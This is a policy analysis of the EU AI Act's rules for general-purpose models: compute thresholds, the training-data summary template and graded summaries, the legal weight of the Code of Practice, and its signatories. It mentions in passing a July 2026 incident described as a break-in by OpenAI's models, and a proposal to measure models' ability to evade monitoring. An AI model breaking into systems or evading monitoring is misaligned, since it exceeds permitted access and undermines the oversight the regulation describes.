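When legislators drafted the Act, training compute was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90–99% of that compute, and more pre-training consistently led to stronger models, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), AI-generated data and further training in reasoning. Epoch AI argues that regulations often fail to count the compute these methods use.

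OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs pace their progress partly by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

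The figure includes training after pre-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter cautioned in a reply that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

Kaplan also compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The test settings varied, so the exact gaps mean little. The comparisons bear on the EU's threshold only indirectly, because they measure loss and the threshold counts operations. But they suggest that developers can add a lot of capability after pre-training, which used to account for nearly all the compute.

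Capability also depends on how much compute a model can use while working on a task, which a count of training operations does not measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that AI agents solve harder problems when testers raise the limit on this compute.

The EU's threshold still has some use. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, was mainly concerned about a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, which Anthropic had called a starting point when it backed California's SB 53. He said in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that this threshold alone could miss capable models and had already left the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, outside regulation. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, so the EU's lower threshold seems to have covered a case that the higher one missed.

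Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, the same as in the AI Act. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation and thinks it may affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This makes the recommendation somewhat more credible, although Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data.

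A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Many of these will probably be well behind the frontier by then, while some efficient models below the threshold may be close to the frontier.

The best argument for counting operations is that a company can do it before a model exists, whereas capability tests require a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that regulators should use compute only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and should update the thresholds and add other measures over time. The AI Act fits this approach fairly well, provided the Commission uses its powers to classify efficient models and adjust the criteria.

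There is little public sign of how it will do that. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on classifying models and assessing systemic risk, but the presumption still depends on compute alone. Anthropic suggests pacing development based on measures of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how far AI contributes to developing new systems. The first two measures would also help decide which models pose systemic risk.

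### What the template asks for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, whether or not copyright protects it. It leaves out material that a model only looks up while answering a question. The summary is for the public, while the Code's Model Documentation Form goes to regulators and customers.

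| Part of the template | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model, release date, types and languages of data, size within broad ranges |
| Public datasets | Names of and links to large datasets, a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and the type of data |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
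| Scraped data | Names and behaviour of crawlers, period of collection, kinds of website, list of top domains |
| User data | Whether it used prompts or data from its other services, and which services |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of digitised books |
| Data processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content |

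The ranges for size are very wide. A provider reports the size of its training text as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The imaginary company with 150 employees, which trained its model on 8 trillion tokens, would therefore report the same range as a company that used 2 billion tokens.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. For example, a provider that used 5 trillion tokens of public text would have to name every dataset above 150 billion tokens.

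For scraped data, a provider ranks the domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a large company used text from 50,000 domains, it would have to name 5,000 of them, while a smaller company would have to name only 1,000. If the smaller company used 12,000 domains, it would have to name 600. Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* notes that the template does not specify whether to measure content in file size, tokens or something else. The choice could change the ranking.

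The list covers only websites that the provider scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. A provider that downloads a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, reports it as a public dataset and lists no domains. It could therefore train on text from millions of websites without naming any of them.

A small publisher is unlikely to appear on the list even if the provider scraped its site. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain.

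The provider must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market, both on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on new data that requires a change to the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. One summary can cover several models if it would be identical for all of them. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish theirs.

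### Trade secrets against the right to know

The Act requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed", but a recital also calls for protecting trade secrets. The AI Office told participants in January 2025 that the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed (AI Office slides, 2025). The Commission received comments from 111 organisations and individuals before settling the template. It decided not to make companies disclose their exact mix of sources, because that could reveal how they select their data. It also asked for very little information about licensed data, since the rightsholders already know about those deals.

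A task force of the French culture ministry had argued for much more detail, saying that naming the main sources would not be enough and that nothing in the Act rules out a list of the protected works used in training (CSPLA, 2024). The Commission replied in its notice that such a list would go beyond a "summary". This is a natural reading of the word, but the same recital says the summary should help rightsholders enforce their rights, which is difficult if they cannot tell whether a company used their work.

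The think tank Open Future had drafted its own blueprint for the template. The final version covers all stages of training, as Open Future wanted, and sorts data sources much as it had proposed. But Open Future complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had replaced precise figures on size and composition with broad ranges.

Providers have reasons for caution beyond competition. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that public disclosure in the EU may create legal exposure elsewhere. It also points out that the AI Office will not check whether a provider used particular works, which leaves rightsholders to prove it in court. xAI is meanwhile fighting a similar disclosure law in California. In November 2026 it asked an appeals court to reverse a judge's refusal to block the law temporarily, according to Popular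 AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The case for secrecy is strongest for the exact mix of data, which the template already lets companies withhold. It is much weaker for the name of a crawler or the version of a public dataset, since neither reveals how a company selects or combines its data. A list of domains falls in between, because it could show competitors which sites a company found most useful.

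Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that laws requiring transparency about training datasets will not create accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning behind AI systems stay hidden. For instance, even a more detailed list of websites would not explain why a developer kept some pages and discarded others.

### How many summaries exist, and how good they are

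The most systematic evidence comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), by researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla. They broke the template into 242 items and weighted them by importance. Each item counts towards either transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) or usefulness (how easily people can find, understand and act on it). One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores.

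A search in January 2026 found only four training-data summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. It began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none from them. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its open model Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. In response to the question of whether public data had gone into the model, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

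Leading companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no training-data summaries in March, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that three companies had released new models without a proper summary even though they had signed the Code.

The later deadline for older models explains part of this. Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, attributed the pattern more to timing than to defiance, but also noted that Anthropic had not used the template for Fable 5, its flagship model at the time, which the later deadline did not cover.

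Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, graded 38 summaries and gave most of them about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By 2 December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries from 28 providers and had graded 64. The number of Chinese providers rose from one in August to four.

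| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

Of the 64 graded summaries, 15 got a B or better for transparency and 11 for usefulness. Most of these came from smaller or non-profit developers, many of them European. All the graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness.

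A low grade does not prove a breach of the law, because the researchers counted optional fields as compulsory and chose the weights themselves. Some developers also have an easier task, such as Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data. The template requires little information about such data.

The specific omissions are harder to excuse. As of August, no provider had listed the websites it scraped. Most named Common Crawl but not the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, which makes it harder for website owners to block them. Others used vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content. The summaries were also hard to find, and the researchers came across several only by accident.

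The researchers counted 46 models without a required summary in December, 14 of them from Google. This number is less certain, because Google publishes summaries for whole families of models. OpenAI has a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it might not need a second one if both models used the same data. The researchers plan to treat such models as separate, but the Commission's notice allows a shared summary if it names every model it covers.

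In August 2026 the Commission sent formal questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a training-data summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

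## What following the Code gives a company in law

A company that follows the Code can offer this as evidence that it meets its duties under the AI Act, but the Commission can examine the evidence and disagree. Some summaries overstate this protection, which is weaker than a harmonised standard would give. The Code's practical benefits are larger than its legal ones, mainly because the Commission has promised to supervise signatories differently from other providers.

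### Three ways to show compliance

Article 53(4) sets out the rule for all providers, and Article 55(2) repeats it almost word for word for providers of models with systemic risk. The AI Omnibus left both unchanged. A provider can rely on a code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. It can instead follow such a standard once there is one, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

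Only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, but people often attribute one to the Code as well. According to a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article on the Code, for example, EU regulators "will assume" that providers following it meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission describes the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards". Legislators confirmed this in recital 41 of the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The law firm Crowell & Moring had already warned in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that following the Code was not conclusive evidence of compliance.

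The Code also does not cover the training-data summary, the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, or compliance with copyright law itself.

It is unclear what happens to the Code when the first standard for models is published. Read literally, Article 53(4) would stop companies relying on codes as soon as the EU published any such standard, even one that covered only cybersecurity. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, a standard gives the presumption of conformity once the AI Office has found it suitable to cover the relevant obligations. The more sensible reading is therefore that a standard replaces the Code only for the obligations that standard covers.

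### The assessment of 1 August 2025

Providers can rely on a code only if the authorities have found it adequate. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the Code was an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, according to the European Commission. The Commission gave its reasons in an opinion, and the Board made its own assessment.

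The Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission acknowledged that the Code had no formal performance indicators but considered the reporting commitments sufficient for now. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes that the opinion linked the Code's commitments to particular duties, such as incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Commission can reassess the Code later.

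The Commission assessed the text of the Code, since no company had yet shown how it worked in practice. The assessment was also not very independent, because the AI Office, which had organised the drafting and advised the experts, is part of the Commission. A negative finding would have left companies without a recognised code on the day their duties began. The text already reflected what the experts, the main providers and the Commission could accept, so it was unlikely to fail the assessment.

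### The power that the Omnibus removed

The 2024 Act also gave the Commission a stronger power to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union", in the original wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu. To do so, the Commission would have needed an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts through a committee of member-state representatives.

The Act did not define general validity. General validity might have made the Code the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign, or it might have given the Code more official backing while leaving it one option among several. The first reading gives the power to grant general validity a clear purpose, but it fits poorly with Article 53(4), which lets providers demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

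A second problem was that Article 53(4) refers to an "approved" code, while the original Article 56 used the word "approve" only for the implementing act. One could therefore argue that a positive assessment was not enough for companies to rely on the Code. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), however, require only the assessment.

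The Commission endorsed the Code on 1 August in an opinion, not an implementing act, and it appears never to have used its stronger power to give the Code general validity. Some lawyers confused the two steps. Latham & Watkins, for example, wrote that the endorsement had given the Code general validity.

Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has been unable to approve codes by implementing act, because the AI Omnibus replaced Article 56(6) and removed that power. Recital 41 explains that formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect. It also confirms that providers can rely on codes "assessed as adequate", which largely settles what "approved" means in Article 53(4). The recital's reference to Article 54(2), which covers companies' authorised representatives, is evidently an error for Article 55(2).

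The change weakened the Commission's position towards companies that refuse to sign. In 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission could give the Code general validity without anyone's signature. It can no longer do so, although recital 117 of the 2024 Act still describes the old power.

The Commission may still be able to write its own common rules under *Article 56*, because the Omnibus changed only the paragraph on assessment. It would first have to find the Code inadequate. The paragraph on common rules also mentions 2 August 2025, and it is not entirely clear whether a finding after that date would count.

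### What signatories get in practice

The main benefit is simpler supervision. For signatories, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory therefore knows roughly what officials will ask for and what a good answer looks like.

The European Commission expects companies that do not follow the Code to report their measures to the AI Office and show how these meet the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares the measures with the Code. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models than companies that follow the Code, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

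Signatories also got some leniency in the first year. The European Commission said in its general Q&A that if signatories did not implement everything immediately, the AI Office would not treat them as having broken the Code or accuse them of violating the Act. The Office would assume good faith and help them reach full compliance. The separate guidance on signing is more cautious, saying that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. It gives cybersecurity as an example of measures that take time.

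This leniency mattered less than it sounds, because the Commission could not fine anyone that year. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned of a two-tier system in which only signatories had protection, but the difference was mostly in how closely the AI Office would work with a company. Verfassungsblog (2025) pointed out that the Commission had recognised the grace period only informally. Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) noted that the delay in enforcement did not rule out private lawsuits. The leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

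Signing the Code can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face up to €600 million. The Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount, and it may treat implemented commitments as a mitigating factor. The Act does not specify a reduction, and a company that ignored its commitments is unlikely to get one.

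### Breaking the Code, leaving it or signing part of it

A signatory that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law. The Commission can fine a provider on grounds such as infringing the Act or giving misleading answers to a formal request for information, but breaking a code is not a separate ground for a fine.

If a signatory reviews its Safety and Security Framework after 14 months instead of 12, it breaks the Code but not necessarily the Act, which has no such deadline. To fine the company, the Commission would need to show that it had failed to assess or mitigate systemic risks properly. Concealing a serious incident would breach both the Code and Article 55 of the Act, and the Commission could fine the company for the Article 55 breach.

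Many cases would be less clear. A company might test a model in-house when the Code called for outside evaluators. Doing so would not prove an infringement, but the company could no longer rely on the Code for that issue and would have to explain why its own tests were enough.

A signatory may withdraw at any time. Its legal duties stay the same, but it loses the benefits of signing and must show compliance by other means. The Commission can presumably still examine what the company did before it withdrew, so a company under investigation would gain little by leaving, except that the Code's more specific commitments would no longer apply to it.

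The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due no later than summer 2027. It can propose updates sooner if technology, risks or experience with the rules change, and it can issue guidance in between. Signatories receive any new text and an invitation to sign it.

Signing the Code does not seem to bind a company to later changes. This is fair to companies, but it also gives them bargaining power whenever the AI Office wants to make the Code stricter. It is unclear how long a company that declined a new version could keep relying on the old one.

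A company that opts out of one chapter loses the benefits only for the duties in that chapter. According to the European Commission, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

The legal basis for signing only the safety chapter is a little uncertain. The Act lets providers of models without systemic risk leave out that chapter, but it does not mention signing it alone. The signature form also treats the Code as a single document, although the Commission published three separately authored chapters. One could argue that a partial signature should not count. But the arrangement benefits providers and the Commission accepts it, so a court case seems unlikely.

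A provider with no systemic-risk models does not need to sign the safety chapter, but it may do so if it specifies which of its models the chapter will cover.

### One question, three companies

Suppose the AI Office asks three companies why each considered the cyber risk of its new model acceptable. The first has signed the Code, the second has not, and the third follows a harmonised standard on assessing systemic risk, although no such standard exists yet.

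| | Signatory | Non-signatory | User of a future standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | Its Framework and Model Report | An account of its own method, perhaps with a gap analysis | Evidence that it met the standard |
| What the AI Office checks first | Whether it kept its commitments | Whether its method is adequate | Whether it applied the standard properly |
| If the AI Office still has doubts | The company must explain why its measures were enough | The company must explain, probably in more detail | The AI Office must disprove conformity |

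A signatory could use outside evaluators, define measurable risk tiers and add a safety margin, and officials could still decide that the margin was too small. Because the Code requires an "appropriate" margin, they could then conclude that the company had not followed the Code. Even if it had, the Code would give it no presumption of conformity, so officials could still find that it had not complied with the law.

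The non-signatory might have a better method, such as estimating the financial damage that attackers could cause with the model instead of only measuring how many simulated networks the model can break into. But it would have to persuade officials who had never assessed that method, and they would probably compare it with the Code anyway.

The third company has the strongest position, but only on matters its standard covers.

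The route a company takes to compliance would probably matter less if the Commission wanted to impose a fine, because the Commission would have to establish an infringement in any case. The presumption is likely to matter most in everyday supervision, where it determines whether the company has to explain how it complies.

### Doubts about the legal design

One objection is that the Code is not really voluntary. Jones Day expects regulators and courts to use it as a reference for compliance, and William Fry described it as close to a baseline. The Commission has also suggested a gap analysis, which supports the objection because even companies that reject the Code may end up measuring themselves against it.

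Companies remain legally free to comply in another way. The AI Omnibus strengthened that freedom by removing a power that might have been used to rule out alternatives. The freedom is less useful to small providers, which may not be able to afford to develop and defend their own method. Without a code, however, they would face the same broad duties with even less guidance.

Courts also have few opportunities to review the Code. A rightsholder who considers it too weak would have to challenge an opinion about a voluntary document, and might struggle to show that the opinion directly affected their legal position. Signatories have little reason to challenge something they chose to sign. An implementing act would have been a more obvious target for a challenge, so the Omnibus probably made review harder.

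A company that is fined can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means and does not have to accept the Code's interpretation of Articles 53 and 55. Arguably, the positive assessment also made the Code part of EU law, which might allow the Court to interpret the Code itself. Court review helps companies more than it helps members of the public who think the Commission is asking too little.

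The third doubt concerns the independent experts, who wrote the Code even though the Act gives them only a supporting role. They worked unpaid, and most were affiliated with institutions outside the EU. Unlike the committees that write European standards, they did not need consensus, so they could adopt rules that many participants opposed. There was no formal vote on the final text. The experts drafted it, companies signed it and the authorities approved it, so it is hard to say who is responsible if a provision turns out badly.

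The experts who drafted the Code had no power to give it legal effect. That took a decision by the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. Private bodies also write harmonised standards, which have a stronger legal effect than the Code.

The secrecy is harder to defend. The experts signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. Some confidentiality was necessary, but a blanket rule makes it hard for outsiders to find out why particular provisions changed, which they would need to know to judge how much influence companies had.

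### How the disinformation code became part of a law

The EU's code on disinformation shows how a voluntary code can gain legal weight. Online platforms and advertising groups adopted it in 2018 as a self-regulatory pledge. A stronger version with 44 commitments and 128 measures followed in 2022. Twitter, now X, left in 2023.

In February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the code under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, with effect from 1 July 2025. The largest platforms already had a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, and the code became a benchmark for how they do so. Those that sign must also have independent auditors check each year whether they keep their commitments.

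The DSA code is still voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance. But a recital of the DSA allows the Commission to consider a platform's unexplained refusal to join when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. The AI Act has no equivalent for companies that refuse the Code. It also does not require yearly outside audits of whether signatories keep their commitments, so the AI Office must do more of the checking itself.

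Unlike the disinformation code, which began as a pledge and later became a way to meet legal duties, the AI Code was tied to legal duties from the start. That probably made the AI Code harder for companies to ignore, but it also meant the drafters had no earlier version to learn from.

Greater legal weight can also lead companies to promise less. In January 2025, before the disinformation code came under the DSA, Google told the Commission it would pull out of the code's fact-checking commitments. The disinformation code let platforms choose among individual commitments, while the AI Code lets companies opt out only by chapter. An AI developer that objects to a single copyright measure must therefore accept it or, as xAI did, give up the benefits of the whole copyright chapter.

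## Who signed and who refused

Euronews reported that the Code had 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for model providers began. They included most of the large American developers and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer joined. None of these positions had changed by September 2026.

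### The signatory list

Counting xAI, which the European Commission lists separately, 27 companies had signed at least one chapter by early August 2025. By 17 April 2026 the Commission listed 28 full signatories, or 29 companies with xAI. The additions included Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and the French software company LINAGORA.

By 1 August 2026, the European Commission's list had shrunk to 21 full signatories plus xAI. Eight small firms, including Accexible, Cyber Institute and Lawise, had left it since April, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gave no reason on the list for these changes.

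According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), even a "potential future provider" can sign. The eight firms may have left, or the Commission may have removed firms without a model before its power to fine providers began on 2 August. None is a well-known model developer, so their departure barely changes how much of the industry the Code covers.

The European Commission still had the same names on its list on 9 September 2026.

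| Type of company | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Large US technology companies and AI developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI; xAI for one chapter |
| Other developers from outside the EU | Bria AI, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Established European companies and model developers | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Pleias |
| Smaller, less well-known firms | AI Studio Delta, Dweve, Open Hippo |

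The list does not show which signatories make models with systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI clearly do, and Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI probably do. Most of the companies the safety chapter was written for have therefore signed it.

Meta is the most important exception. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta published no benchmarks to support this claim. If the claim is true, the Commission could classify the model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

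DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers have not signed either. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* points out that the Act covers American and Chinese providers if they make their models available in the EU. It is less clear which Chinese models pose systemic risk in the legal sense, because some Chinese developers have trained strong models with relatively little compute.

### Why companies signed

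Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the code, and OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, the day after the code's publication, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral does not appear to have explained its decision in detail. It had complained about compliance costs in 2023, so its early commitment suggests it found the final text manageable.

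In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the code's current version. It said that signing reinforced measures it already had, such as its Preparedness Framework and the system cards it publishes with major models. Most of the announcement is about business. OpenAI described EU countries as among its top markets and launched a campaign for data centres, education projects and government partnerships in Europe.

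Anthropic said the Code advanced "transparency, safety and accountability" and would set a baseline through safety frameworks that build on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It also wanted the rules to stay flexible, because the industry is still working out how to assess some risks.

Both companies already did much of what the safety chapter requires, so signing meant less new work for them than for a company starting from nothing. They also stood to gain if their competitors had to take on similar burdens. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence that the Code changed what they do, though their stated reasons may still be sincere.

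Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said the final text was better for innovation than the first version. But it warned that departures from copyright law, "steps that slow approvals" and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. It promised to keep arguing for a "pro-innovation approach", which it can do as a member of the Signatory Taskforce.

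Microsoft gave the least explanation. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters, "I think it's likely we will sign", in remarks reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He added that the company wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. According to Euronews, he said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

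xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on it. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Star, and singled out the copyright provisions as over-reach. The complaint covered the Act as well as the Code, but refusing to sign two chapters frees xAI only from the Code's specific commitments.

In July 2026 Meta signed a different EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers the marking and labelling of synthetic images, sound, video and text under Article 50 of the Act. PPC Land (2026) explains that a company can accept that code and reject the one for general-purpose models without contradicting itself. Meta signed five days before the labelling duties began and warned that too many labels could overwhelm people.

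About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Meta, had signed the labelling code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). xAI was not on the list. Meta's signature suggests that it objects to the content of the General-Purpose AI Code, or to the duties that the Code spells out, rather than to EU codes as such.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

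Joel Kaplan did not name any provisions in his statement. Google, the industry association CCIA Europe and the providers who took part in the drafting made more specific objections, which can be used to test the claim.

| Objection | What the Code requires | What Articles 53 and 55 require | Does the Code add to the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory outside testing | Independent evaluators before release, with exceptions | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Yes |
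| Copyright complaints | A contact point and diligent handling | A copyright policy | Yes, slightly |
| Copyright opt-outs | Obeying robots.txt and other suitable protocols | Identifying and respecting opt-outs, including with state-of-the-art technology | Mostly detail |
| Exposure of trade secrets | A full Model Report for the AI Office by the time of release | Technical documentation on request | Yes, in timing and content |
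| Slower approvals | A complete risk assessment before release | Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | Mostly detail |

Outside testing is the best example for Meta's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act. Article 55 does not mention independent evaluators, and a recital of the Act accepts "internal or independent external testing". There are good reasons for the Code's stricter approach, since a company has an interest in finding its own model safe.

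The Model Report requirement also goes beyond Articles 53 and 55, which do not require a company to send the AI Office a safety report for every release. But Article 56 calls for participants in a code to report regularly on what they have done, so the requirement has some basis in the Act. The AI Office must also keep trade secrets confidential.

Google's worry about approvals is less clear. The Code does not let the AI Office veto releases, and the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. A thorough assessment can delay a launch, but a company can hardly assess and mitigate serious risks without taking some time.

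The Code is meant to help providers meet their existing obligations and creates no new legal ones, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, but its drafters added a lot to what the Act says. EPRS counts 40 measures in the final Code, whereas Articles 53 and 55 of the Act list eight main duties between them. Meta is right that some of the measures go beyond what the Act requires, but "far beyond" is an exaggeration, because most of them are ways of carrying out those duties.

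The drafters' additions may matter even to companies that refuse to sign. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If officials treat every measure in the Code as a minimum requirement, the additions could affect Meta almost as much as if it had signed.

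The argument about legal uncertainty is weaker. The Code uses vague words like "appropriate", but the Act is vaguer still. In Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, lawyers at William Fry found that the final text left key questions unanswered. A company that refuses to sign still faces those questions, and has less guidance on what the AI Office will accept.

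When Meta releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw downloaded copies or limit access to vetted users, two of the safeguards that the Code suggests. But Article 55 also applies to open models with systemic risk, so Meta would face this problem even without the Code.

### What companies gain and lose by signing

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories expected less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. They also avoided the cost of proving compliance another way, a cost Meta can afford much more easily than a small developer.

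Reputation and customers probably mattered too. The Commission publishes the names of signatories that agree to be named, and it told companies that signing would increase trust among "other stakeholders" as well as officials. A bank that builds a product on another company's model has reason to prefer a supplier with a recognised way of complying.

Direct evidence of such demands is thin, but the list of signatories fits the explanation fairly well. Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow all sell mainly or heavily to businesses, while Meta, which refused to sign, earns most of its money from advertising. OpenAI mentioned European business customers and developers when it announced that it would sign. But this is only a pattern, and Google, which signed, also depends on advertising.

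Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation gave the companies a political justification for refusing, but most of the large American developers signed anyway. They seem to have cared more about access to the European market and a good relationship with its regulator. They had also won concessions during the drafting, which made signing easier.

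Meta seems to have been reluctant to accept outside checks on its models in the United States as well as in Europe, so hostility to European regulation does not fully explain its refusal to sign. In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for federal review, and Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

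### What refusers have done instead

MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted that Meta would have to find its own way to comply. The public cannot see most of what Meta has done since, because companies report their measures to the AI Office. Meta does not appear to have published a comparison of its measures with the Code.

The public evidence comes mainly from Meta's safety framework. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 and said that the model had received extra safety training and met the framework's thresholds (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Meta chose those thresholds itself, as the Code's signatories choose theirs, but signatories have also promised to give the AI Office a full account of their tests and reasoning.

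It is unclear which duties apply to Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By the usual estimate, training it took more than 10^25 operations only if Meta used more than about 40 trillion tokens.

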